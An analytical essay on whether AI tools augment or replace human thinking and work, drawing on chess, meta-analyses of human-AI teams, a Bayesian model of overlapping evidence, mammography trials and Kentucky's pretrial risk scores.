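David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute for complex systems research, distinguishes tools by what their users can do without them. In Nautilus' *Will A.I. Harm Us?* (2016), he writes about cognitive artefacts, the design researcher Donald Norman's term for made things that help with mental tasks. Krakauer calls an abacus "complementary" because expert users learn to picture the beads and can then calculate without it. He calls a calculator "competitive" because someone who uses it to multiply 1,237 by 456 is no better at multiplying afterwards. He also counts satellite navigation as competitive, and in an interview for The Generalist's *Maintaining Human Intelligence in the AI Era* (2025) he extended the term to large language models.

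The legal philosopher John Danaher, writing for IEET, an institute for technology ethics, finds the distinction useful but too simple. He thinks much better with a notepad and pen. He can't reproduce the notepad in his head, as an expert can with an abacus, but the notepad doesn't do his thinking for him. He suggests that Krakauer's complementary artefacts are like training wheels, and that people never outgrow a separate group of tools, yet never hand their thinking over to them.

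Krakauer's test also does not distinguish between a person who is no better without the tool than she was before and one who is worse. The adult with the calculator is no better at arithmetic when she puts it down. She has no reason to regret that, though she might if she had become worse.

Carter and Nielsen instead distinguish outsourcing thought from transforming it. People outsource a problem when they ask a computer for the answer. A tool transforms their thought when they absorb its operations and begin to think with them, as Photoshop users learn to think in layers.

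Their main example is a tool for designing fonts. It relies on a model that learned from more than 50,000 fonts to describe a letter of 64 by 64 pixels, or 4,096 values, with only 40 numbers. To make a font bolder, the tool averages those 40 numbers over a set of bold fonts (**b**) and over a set of ordinary ones (**n**). It then adds some fraction *t* of the difference to the numbers for the designer's own font (**z**):

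**z**′ = **z** + *t*(**b** − **n**).

The tool changes the letter's proportions as well as its thickness. In a capital A, for example, it lowers the crossbar to keep the enclosed space above it open and the letter legible. Professional designers do the same, but nobody wrote that rule into the program. An amateur who experiments with the tool might learn the principle and apply it with a pencil.

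Carter and Nielsen don't test whether anyone did. A user in a hurry could instead accept the first bold font she gets, which would be outsourcing. People can also learn something false from a tool. Carter and Nielsen mention that in some models of faces, adding a smile also made the face look more feminine, because more of the women than the men in the training pictures were smiling. If a user came to associate smiles with women as a result, the tool would have transformed her thinking for the worse.

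In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) coin the word "midtended" for thinking that falls between what a person intends from within and what outside tools contribute. The word seems to fit the chatbot's unrequested offer in the resignation letter, once the man has read and kept it.

### People who serve machines

The writer Cory Doctorow cares more about who is in control. In a speech excerpted in *The Reverse-Centaur's Guide to AI* (2026), he says that a "centaur" in automation theory is a person assisted by a machine, such as anyone driving a car. A "reverse centaur" is "a machine head on a human body". His example is an Amazon delivery driver surrounded by cameras. She loses points if she looks in a forbidden direction, the cameras monitor her mouth because the job doesn't allow singing, and she is reported if she misses her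 quota. She is there because the van can't drive itself or carry a parcel to the porch. According to Ars Technica's *How to burst the AI bubble* (2026), Doctorow has since written a book on the subject.

This is Licklider's "humanly extended machine" with an employer who sets the pace. The driver still does all of the driving, so a list of tasks would show that the machine has replaced nothing, but it would omit the machine's influence on where she looks. That influence might make the roads safer, and Doctorow doesn't compare accident rates. He also says that AI can't do people's jobs, which is too sweeping now that agents do a large part of some of them.

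The driver knows what the cameras penalise and obeys to keep her job, but she may start singing as soon as she gets home. The employee with the sorting agent, by contrast, may have changed her mind about what is important without realising it. Doctorow's term therefore describes a loss of control more clearly than a change in judgement.

### Decisions that nobody should hand over

In 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated some of a therapist's conversation. He was disturbed that people who used it thought the computer was intelligent. Ten years later, in *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he argued that computers should not make certain decisions even if they could make them correctly.

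In a passage that Berry (2024) quotes in *Judging Computation*, Weizenbaum grants that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and may even get some of them right, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". SSRC's short entry on his book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, explains that he separated deciding, which people can program, from choosing, which depends on judgement and draws on emotion as well as calculation.

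Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, restated the book as an argument with two premises. The first is that it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons. The second is that computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore any experience that people can't put into words. The conclusion is that we shouldn't use computers for tasks that require understanding and empathy.

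Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, thought the first premise was hard to apply. Elections, for instance, treat voters as anonymous, and most people want them to. He also thought a program was dangerous mainly when a poor manager used it. A competent manager understands the basis for the program's decisions and remains able and willing to override them. Programmers can help her by making the program show its reasoning and answer questions about its assumptions.

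His reply works only while the manager's judgement remains independent of the program. After years of using it, she may come to notice what it displays and weigh things as it does. She would still have the authority to override it, but she would seldom see a reason to. Buchanan himself reports Weizenbaum's worry that managers and doctors no longer feel responsible for what programs decide, and he agrees that some have given up responsibility to technology.

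Weizenbaum's argument also has a gap. He writes that "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom", since nobody knows how to make computers wise. The word "now" leaves open that someone might find out, while "always and necessarily" rules it out. The weaker claim is easier to defend, but it depends on what computers lack, so it could stop being true. To defend the stronger claim, he might say that a defendant is entitled to a judge who knows what it would be like to go to prison, an argument that figures on a computer's accuracy wouldn't answer.

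### Whether the tool is part of the mind

All these critics separate the person from the tool and then ask how the person has changed. Some philosophers think this separation is a mistake. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, argue that thinking can extend beyond the brain.

Clark and Chalmers begin with Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players take about 1,000 milliseconds to rotate a shape mentally, but only about 300 to rotate it on the screen, including the time to select the button. They often rotate it on the screen just to find out whether it will fit. If an implant in a player's brain did the rotating, we would call it part of her thinking. Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently just because it is outside her head.

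Their best-known example involves two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he looks up the address in a notebook that he carries everywhere. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did before she recalled it. They point to four features of his case:

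1. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
2. He can get the information without difficulty.
3. He automatically accepts what he reads there.
4. He consciously accepted the information at some point in the past, and wrote it down for that reason.

They aren't sure that the fourth is necessary, since people might also acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or through tampering with their memories.

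If Clark and Chalmers are right, testing Otto without his notebook is like testing Inga after removing part of her brain, and a poor result wouldn't show that he thinks badly. They consider the objection that real thinking is whatever a person can do anywhere without equipment, an ability they call the "Naked Mind". They reply that what matters is whether a resource is reliably there when needed. Brains also fail at times, as when people are asleep or drunk.

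This is a strong answer to anyone who would judge people only by what they can do without tools, but it is less useful for defending chatbots. Otto wrote the address in his notebook himself, while someone who asks a chatbot a question usually gets an answer she has never considered. Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would probably fail their conditions unless a user was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting of them. That describes many more people now than it did in 1998. But a chatbot would then count as part of someone's mind partly because she had stopped questioning it, and critics of AI worry about that kind of automatic trust.

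Even a bad tool can be part of someone's mind. Clark and Chalmers imagine a Twin Otto who wrote down 51st Street in his notebook by mistake. The notebook leads him to the wrong street, though it is as much a part of his mind as Otto's notebook is of Otto's.

Their theory can even strengthen the objection. They suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. If an app is part of its user's mind, a company that changes the app's recommendations without asking her has altered her mind without asking her. Supporters of embedded cognition, a rival view that *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* compares with the extended mind, deny that tools are literally parts of anyone's mind, but they could still object to what the company did.

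Most theories of the extended mind put a living person at the centre. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* challenges that assumption and proposes "human-extended machine cognition", a philosophical idea similar to the reverse centaur.

### Whether change is a harm

Engelbart saw changing how people thought as an aim, not a harm, and there is some historical support for his view. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful and give them only the appearance of wisdom. But as Danaher observes, nobody now regrets the invention of writing. It freed people from having to memorise so much, and they used the time to think about other things.

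Danaher takes a more general point from Norman, who held that cognitive artefacts change what the mind has to do rather than amplifying or replacing it. A person who uses a to-do list has to write it, keep it somewhere and look at it, instead of searching her memory. Carter and Nielsen give the example of Descartes, who showed in 1637 how to express geometry in algebra. Mathematicians could then think about both subjects in ways they couldn't before.

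These examples refute the claim that any change in human thinking is a loss. They don't show that a particular change is good, and comparing a video feed to writing and algebra makes the feed look better than it is. Danaher also doubts that people will always find something equally worthwhile to do with the effort they save. If machines became better than people at every mental task, people might have nothing left to move on to.

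### Which standard to use

The standard that separates a good change from a bad one depends on what has changed. For a change in what people can do unaided, we should ask whether a person can do less without the tool than she could have done if she had never used it. Otto can't find the museum without his notebook, but the notebook passes this test because his disease took away his memory, and he would remember no better if he had never owned one. The child's calculator fails the test because the child would have learned to add without it.

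A real loss may still be worth accepting. Suppose a doctor used to diagnose 80 patients in 100 correctly. With a new tool she gets 90 right, but after some years she gets only 70 right without it. If the tool is available for a share *s* of her patients, she gets

90*s* + 70(1 − *s*) = 70 + 20*s*

right out of every 100. That is more than 80 as long as the tool is available over half the time. The average hides a risk, however, because she may also need the lost skill to catch the tool's mistakes.

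It also matters which ability she loses. As Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) note, mental training usually makes people better at the task they practise but not at thinking in general. If losses are equally specific, giving up long division shouldn't damage an adult's ability to follow an argument. This is an inference from evidence about gains, and it is less reassuring about a child, who needs arithmetic to learn algebra.

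The quality of people's decisions is often the better standard for judging changes in what they notice and how they weigh it. We can check whether a doctor notices more tumours or a traveller finds the right street. But there isn't always a result to check. Danaher discusses the philosopher Evan Selinger, who argues that some acts are valuable because the person is consciously doing them, such as sending a message to remind someone that you love them. An app might word the message better, but the act would lose that value because the sender hadn't consciously done it. Weizenbaum went further and denied that a correct result could always justify a decision.

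Judging the quality of a decision doesn't help when the tool has changed what someone wants. The man who buys a racing bicycle has made a good decision by the standard of his new aims but wasted his money by the standard of his old ones. We can instead ask whether he would approve of the change in his aims if he understood how it came about. He might be glad to have discovered racing, or annoyed to learn that the app recommended those videos because they kept people watching.

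A person may approve of a tool only because it has changed her. Krakauer compares recommendation systems to the lotus in the *Odyssey*. Some of Odysseus's sailors ate it, stopped caring about home, and wept when he forced them back to the ships. They would have approved of the lotus after eating it, but presumably not before. The earlier judgement isn't always wiser, though, since someone who has never learned to read is a poor judge of what reading would do for her.

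A fairer test would be to explain how the tool works and ask her twice, once before she starts using it and again after she has spent some time without it. If she says yes both times, that is good evidence that she endorses the change. A child doesn't yet know what arithmetic is for, so she can't answer this way, and adults have to decide when she may have the calculator.

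## Whether people and machines together outperform machines alone

The first three views all assume that a person who works with a machine adds something to the result, even if the machine changes her judgement. According to a fourth view, she adds something only for a while. At first the machine is too weak to help. Later, the two together do better than either could alone, which researchers call complementarity. But machines improve faster than people do, so eventually her contribution makes no difference or makes the result worse. On this view, augmentation is a stage on the way to automation, as Licklider suspected.

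Raisch and Krakowski also describe augmentation turning into automation, but they expect firms to need their experts again. People who hold the fourth view expect firms to stop needing experts for one task after another.

### From Advanced Chess to drawn games

In 1985, the year he became world chess champion, Garry Kasparov played 32 chess computers at the same time and beat them all. In 1997 he lost a match to Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) recalls that computers seemed to be good at exactly what people found hard, and vice versa, so he wondered what would happen if a person and a computer played as partners.

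In 1998, Garry Kasparov played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, with each player using a PC running the chess software of his choice. Kasparov called the format Advanced Chess. A month earlier he had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid games without computers. With computers they drew 3–3. Both men could use their computers to catch blunders, so Kasparov could no longer win by calculating better than his opponent. He had more time to think about strategy, though both players had little time to consult their computers.

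In 2005 the website Playchess.com held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and computers. Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. The winners were two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who used three ordinary computers. Cramton was rated 1685 and Stephen just under 1400, about 1,000 points below some of the grandmasters in the tournament. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that they won the final 2.5–1.5 against the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who also had computers and a strong colleague to help him.

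The winners explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, either from experience or because the programs agreed on them. Then they divided up the analysis and compared different programs' evaluations of each line. They knew how each program tended to evaluate certain kinds of position, and where it did not search far enough ahead.

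They also used information that the programs didn't have. In the only game of the final that wasn't drawn, Stephen chose an opening he had tested in hundreds of computer games, guessing that Dobrov wouldn't expect it. When Dobrov started spending two or three minutes on each move, they concluded that he was unprepared. At move 16 Stephen played a pawn advance he had seen in someone else's correspondence game. At move 23 they rejected the move that almost every program ranked first, because they thought another would force Dobrov to misplace his queen.

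Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat a strong computer, and even a strong player with a machine and a worse process. One tournament with a four-game final is limited evidence for such a general claim. The amateurs' process also depended on the programs having weaknesses that a person could learn.

Two years later, a 32-processor computer playing on its own came first among 112 participants and qualified for the finals with nine others, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007). Nickel (2007) reports in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* that the computer finished sixth in the finals, and that the team of Vasik Rajlich and his wife Iweta, an international master, won.

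The economist Tyler Cowen, who discussed freestyle chess in his book *Average is Over*, still thought in 2013 that a person with a computer played better than a computer alone, provided the person knew what he was doing. His Marginal Revolution post that year, *What are humans still good for?*, cites data from Kenneth Regan, an expert on computer chess, in which such pairs had played a striking share of the most accurate games on record. But Cowen warned in the headline that their advantage might soon end. Regan's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* explains that an earlier version of his study used a chess program to analyse the games. This method may underrate people, since a program can count a move as a mistake when it is better than the program's own choice.

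Correspondence chess, in which opponents send each other their moves and may consult engines (chess programs), suggests that people now add little to what machines can do alone. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes winning the 32nd world championship with two more wins than losses, compared with nine more in a tournament he won in 1996. One of his wins in the championship came from a clerical error. Strong tournaments now regularly end with every game drawn.

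Edwards used to beat opponents by finding what their engines missed. In one game, the engines of the time recommended castling at move 21, which kept White a pawn ahead but let Black block the position and draw. Edwards moved a rook instead and reached an endgame he could win. Engines that use neural networks, which learn to evaluate positions from examples, leave few such chances. In the world final, he tried a plan that took 37 moves to get his opponent to advance one pawn to the square he wanted. The next step would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50. He changed his plan, but the game was still drawn.

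If both sides play almost perfectly, even good advice can't produce a win, so drawn games don't quite prove that the human partner adds nothing. A direct test would pit people working with engines against the same engines playing alone, and Edwards reports no such match. Still, a human partner is of little practical use if their help no longer changes the results.

Meanwhile, engines kept helping people who play without them. Kasparov wrote in 2010 that children in countries with few coaches could now train at home against a top-level opponent. Bobby Fischer's 1958 record as the youngest grandmaster had stood until 1991, and younger players had since broken it twenty times. Training with engines also made players care less about whether a move looked right or followed established theory and more about whether it worked, so people were "starting to play more like computers". This kind of augmentation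 doesn't end when the machine becomes stronger, because spectators and players still want to see what people can do.

### What chess has that most work lacks

Because chess has fixed rules, a program can play any number of practice games, each with a clear result. A manager who hires an accountant may wait a year to learn whether she chose well, and never learns how the rejected candidates would have done.

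In chess, both players can see the whole board. Kasparov contrasted this with poker, in which players hide their cards and bluff, though he noted that poker programs were improving too. In medicine, a doctor may notice that a patient winces when he sits down or answers differently when his wife leaves the room. Software can't use these observations unless someone records them.

Finally, the rules of chess set the goal. A lawyer handling a divorce has to find out whether her client would rather keep the house or stay on good terms with his former wife, and she has no measure like games won to determine which is better for him. Chess is therefore good evidence that people can become unnecessary for choosing the best way to reach a given goal, but very weak evidence about choosing the goal itself. Edwards goes further and expects accountants, doctors, artists and lawyers to come under similar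 pressure within a decade, but he supports this forecast only with chess games.

### The two baselines

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments on many tasks, from studies published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together.

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled results using Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the usual spread of individual scores. Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone by 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74 per cent of people without it. But the combinations did worse, by 0.23, than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

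Someone who must keep people in charge, perhaps for legal reasons, will care mainly about the first comparison. The second comparison bears on the fourth view. It is a demanding test because the researchers could identify the better partner after the experiment, whereas an employer has to choose beforehand. Picking the higher of two measured averages also favours whichever scored above its true level by chance, so the baseline may be slightly too high.

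The average also combines opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the machine.

They illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and people with AI 69 per cent. This is what we would expect if people had replaced the AI's answer with their own in 22 per cent of cases, chosen blindly:

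0.78 × 73 + 0.22 × 55 ≈ 69.

When classifying pictures of birds, people alone scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. Choosing at random between the person's answer and the AI's can't produce a score above 81 per cent, so people must have had some idea of when to follow the AI.

People working with the AI could also have done better on the hotel reviews. If the person and the AI made their mistakes independently, at least one of them would have been right about 88 per cent of the time, but the participants couldn't tell when the AI's judgement was better than their own.

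The type of task mattered as well. Combinations lost 0.27 on decision tasks, in which people choose from a fixed set of options, and gained 0.19 on creative tasks, such as writing a text or making an image. Only 34 of the 370 measurements came from creative tasks, so the gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types was statistically significant. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average was positive, but three are too few to support a conclusion.

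Explaining the AI's answers made no significant difference. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the same 74 papers, offers a possible reason. Explanations were associated with gains in studies that told participants whether they had been right, and with losses in studies that didn't. A bird-watcher can't learn which explanations to believe unless she sometimes finds out that a plausible one supported the wrong identification. The studies also differed in other ways, so experiments would be needed to confirm this.

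Most of the AI in those experiments was older than chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 measurements from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, this time by 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI by itself, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. Leaving out unusual experiments reduced the loss to 0.20. The loss remains with newer AI, but it isn't clear that it has grown, because the margins of error overlap with those from 2024.

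The new review also found better results where people and AI divided the work, though the researchers warn that other features of those experiments may explain this. They used AI agents to search for papers, decide which to include and extract the numbers, and checked samples of 30 papers at each step. An agent built on another company's model agreed with 83 per cent of the decisions about which papers to include. The review includes only peer-reviewed experiments, so many of them probably used models well behind those of late 2026.

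In a trial of diagnostic reasoning, doctors using GPT-4 did worse than GPT-4 alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's median scores as 74 per cent for doctors without GPT-4, 76 per cent for doctors with it, and 92 per cent for GPT-4 alone. A hospital that compared only the two groups of doctors would have concluded that the model was of little use.

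### Radiologists and breast screening

The CheXpert experiment, in which AI predictions didn't help radiologists on average, is another such case. Autor and Manyika blamed the tool's design. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, who ran the experiment, looked instead at how the radiologists combined the predictions with what they already knew (*Combining human expertise with artificial intelligence*, 2023). According to Margondai and colleagues' summary, the radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings.

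These mistakes can work in opposite directions. A radiologist who gives the AI too little weight changes her mind too rarely when it disagrees with her. If she treats its prediction as independent, she becomes too confident when it agrees, because both may be responding to the same shadow on the X-ray. Correcting only one mistake might therefore not help. If a hospital persuaded her to trust the AI more, she would also give more weight to evidence she had already counted.

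A much larger study, in breast screening, had a better result. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 per cent less common in the AI group, though that difference could be due to chance. According to ecancer (2026), interim results had also shown a 44 per cent cut in radiologists' reading workload.

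The trial is strong evidence that AI can improve screening in ordinary practice. It doesn't contradict the meta-analyses, because it compared radiologists who had AI with the easier baseline of radiologists who didn't. No group of women had their scans read by AI alone, so we can't tell how much the radiologists contributed to the 80.5 per cent. The system also reduced the radiologists' workload, so it both augmented them and automated part of their reading.

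### Counting the same evidence twice

Correlation neglect means treating related pieces of evidence as if they were independent. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a rare disease that show how much this can matter.

Suppose 100 people in 100,000 have a disease. A doctor flags 70 per cent of those who have it and 1 per cent of those who don't, so she flags 70 ill people and 999 healthy ones. Only 6.5 per cent of the people she flags are ill.

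Suppose she now gets an AI tool exactly as accurate as she is. If its mistakes are independent of hers, it flags 49 of the 70 ill patients she flagged and about 10 of the 999 healthy ones. When both flag a patient, the chance that the patient is ill rises to 83.1 per cent, which may be enough to start treatment.

If the tool instead relies on the same sign as she does and flags exactly the same people, its agreement adds nothing, and the chance that a flagged patient is ill is still 6.5 per cent. If she treats the agreement as independent evidence, she will put that chance at 83.1 per cent and expect about 888 of her 1,069 flagged patients to be ill, when only 70 are. The tool is no less accurate than before and she still makes the decision herself, but she is now much more likely to treat healthy people.

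Most real cases lie between these extremes. Amin and colleagues therefore define an overlap, written λ (lambda), as the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. It ranges from 0, when all of the evidence is new to her, to 1, when none of it is.

### The point at which the machine does best alone

With this measure, Amin and colleagues can work out when a person should use an AI, ignore it or step aside. In their model, someone estimates a number, such as how many weeks a building project will take. She starts with a rough idea from similar projects, adds her own evidence about this one, and then receives the AI's estimate. Each source's precision is 1 divided by the variance of its errors, so a more precise source makes smaller errors.

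Let *p* be the precision of the rough idea, *h* that of her own evidence and *a* that of the AI's, and let *T* be their sum. If she gives each source the weight its precision deserves but ignores the overlap, the average square of her error is

1/*T* + 2λ*a*/*T*².

The first term is the error she would make if all the evidence were separate. The second is the error that overlap adds, partly because the AI gives her less new information and partly because she counts the shared evidence twice. Without the AI, her error would be 1/(*p* + *h*). The AI starts from the same rough idea, and its own error is 1/(*p* + *a*).

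Suppose *p* and *h* are both 1, and she already has 60 per cent of the AI's evidence. The table gives the average squared error for three AI systems, so lower is better. The last column shows the error she could achieve if she allowed for the overlap correctly.

| Precision of the AI | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI, double-counting | Person with AI, allowing for overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
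| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | 0.492 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.444 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.397 |

The weakest AI makes the person's estimate slightly worse, because it mostly repeats what she already knows and she mistakes the repetition for confirmation. With an AI as precise as she is, the two together do better than either alone. With the best AI, she does better than she does by herself, but the AI alone does better still. In this example, the AI alone begins to outperform the pair when its precision reaches about 1.21, roughly a fifth above hers.

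Which arrangement works best as the AI improves depends on the overlap. If the overlap is below one half, even a weak AI helps. In this example, if it is above three quarters, the pair is never the best choice, and the person should work alone until the AI overtakes her. Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is inevitable if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. Their conclusion is the opposite of the economists' prediction that better tools make automation less likely, because here the automated system improves too.

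A person who allowed for the overlap correctly would never make the AI's estimate worse. In the last row she improves on it by only 0.003, which may not be worth her salary. So a firm might have reason to automate even without correlation neglect.

Amin and colleagues suggest raising the threshold by training people to recognise shared evidence, designing screens that separate what is new from what the user already knows, and training AI to predict what people miss. Another option is to have a formula, rather than the person, combine the judgments. With the formula that merged doctors' diagnoses with those of language models, the doctors didn't have to judge how much of their evidence the models already had. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that combinations of several doctors and several models did best.

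The threshold can also fall because using the machine changes what the person knows. Amin and colleagues treat the overlap as a stable feature of each field, but they note that it can shift if people redirect their attention. Suppose the builder in the example used to walk round the site and talk to the foreman, and now mostly reads the AI's dashboard. She may know as much as before, but more of what she knows is also available to the AI. If the overlap rises from 60 to 75 per cent while her accuracy stays the same, the threshold falls from 1.21 to 1, and the AI does best alone as soon as it matches her.

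This theoretical model assumes that people give the AI the weight its precision deserves, which the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study did not do. It also assumes that the task has a correct answer, so it covers prediction but not judgement. A firm could use it to decide whose estimate of the finishing date to rely on, but not whether to finish sooner by making the crew work at weekends.

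### Mathematics and freelance work

By late 2026, AI systems were doing some work that no person had managed, with or without a machine. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. Its models found the proof on 18 October and translated it into Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer, the next day. In a LessWrong analysis, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, compared with a previous record of four in a whole year.

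Like chess, mathematical proof has fixed rules and a clear result. Software can check every step, so people can know that a machine has succeeded without being better than it. Mathematicians still chose the problems, often decades earlier, because they thought the answers would matter.

Freelance work is a harder test of the fourth view. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gives AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its model Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for two other leading models.

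*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. The current level of the index supports this claim, since models from companies whose systems settle famous conjectures still fall short of a professional on most freelance projects. The rate of change supports the claim less, since the score rose more than sixteenfold in about a year. But the index may overstate how well AI does on open-ended work in general, because each project comes with a brief that a client has already written and a finished example to compare with.

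The index also tests agents working alone, so it can't show whether a freelancer using the same model would do better than either would alone. She probably would on projects where the model usually fails, if she can recognise the failures. The meta-analyses suggest that her advantage would shrink in the kinds of project where the model becomes better than she is, and that she might not notice when that happened.

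Kapoor and colleagues also argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on how capable AI is. A hospital may keep radiologists even after software alone could read the scans better, because the law requires it or patients want it. Augmentation would then last longer than accuracy alone would justify.

Margondai and colleagues distinguish between setting goals and checking results, two kinds of work that people might keep. Checking is less likely to remain human work, because computers already check proofs and a person who is worse than the machine may reject good answers. Goal setting is more likely to, because better predictions don't determine what people should want. But people usually choose goals from the options they know about. A client who asks an AI for three shop designs still decides which one to build, but she may never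 think of a fourth.

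## How risk scores change decisions in courts and public offices

Like the client with three shop designs, a judge who receives a risk score still makes the final decision. The score is a prediction, a number estimating how likely a person is to do something, such as miss a court date. Deciding how much risk justifies jailing someone who has not been convicted is a judgement, which American courts leave to the judge. Engineers call this kind of system decision support because it gives a score or recommendation to the person who makes the formal decision, and on paper it is a clear case of augmentation.

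After an arrest, a judge can let the defendant go home until trial or set money bail, a sum he must deposit before the jail releases him. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes the case of Keith White, who faced drug and gun charges in Kentucky in August 2018. The judge set bail at $7,500, which White couldn't pay, so he spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

### How a score reaches the judge

Kentucky has used risk scores since 1976. In the version it used from March 2011 to mid-2013, a court officer interviewed the defendant and answered twelve yes-or-no questions, each worth a fixed number of points. State employees had set the points by checking which facts about past defendants were associated with missed court dates and new arrests. The last column shows the points for an invented defendant.

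| Fact about the defendant | Points | Invented defendant |
|---|---|---|
| New charge while another case is pending | 7 | 7 |
| Earlier conviction for felony escape | 3 | 0 |
| No verified local address for the past year | 2 | 2 |
| Warrant for, or record of, failing to appear in court | 2 | 2 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 2 | 2 |
| History of drug or alcohol abuse | 2 | 0 |
| No verified means of support | 1 | 0 |
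| Current charge is a class A, B or C felony | 1 | 0 |
| Earlier failure to appear for a traffic offence | 1 | 0 |
| Earlier felony conviction | 1 | 0 |
| Earlier conviction for a violent crime | 1 | 0 |
| On probation or parole for a felony | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **24** | **13** |

Scores from 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. One missed court date for a traffic offence would therefore have moved this man from moderate to high risk. The judge wouldn't have known how close he was to the high-risk level. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) explains that the officer phoned the judge within 24 hours and could tell her the level but not the points. She then decided in a few minutes.

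Other scores work in a similar way. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which more than 40 American counties use, adds up points for nine risk factors. Its designers derived the points from about 750,000 records.

Until June 2011, Kentucky gave judges a risk score without any advice. That month a new law recommended that judges set no money bail for defendants with low or moderate scores. This moved the system up to level 4 on the ten-level automation scale, where a computer suggests one option. About 90 per cent of cases qualified, although judges had previously decided against money bail in only 32 per cent. To keep the old rate, the legislature would have had to set the cutoff at below 4 points instead of below 14. Data on past defendants can't show which cutoff is right, because that depends on how many people the state is willing to jail, which the legislature had already judged when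 it chose the cutoff for the recommendation.

A risk score can affect a decision by making the judge's prediction more or less accurate. It can also change how much weight she gives to risk compared with her other aims, such as letting a defendant keep his job. Its effect also depends on which defendants she overrides it for. Even an accurate score could produce unfair results if judges followed it for some defendants and ignored it for others.

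### A recommendation with no new information

Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used the Kentucky law to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of the risk score. In June 2011 the points and risk levels stayed the same, and only the recommendation was new. Lenient decisions, meaning those without money bail, rose by about 50 per cent for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Albright used high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation, as the comparison. If recommendations worked only by informing judges, this one should have had no effect, because it added no information about the defendants.

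The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some of the effect may have come from judges learning the level for the first time. To estimate how much, Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, an earlier version of the paper, looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. Being on the low side raised the chance of a lenient decision by 6.7 percentage points before the law and 8.3 afterwards. The ratio of these effects, about 0.81, suggests that judges were already using the levels in about four-fifths of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, the 2025 version estimates that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent for defendants near the moderate–high boundary.

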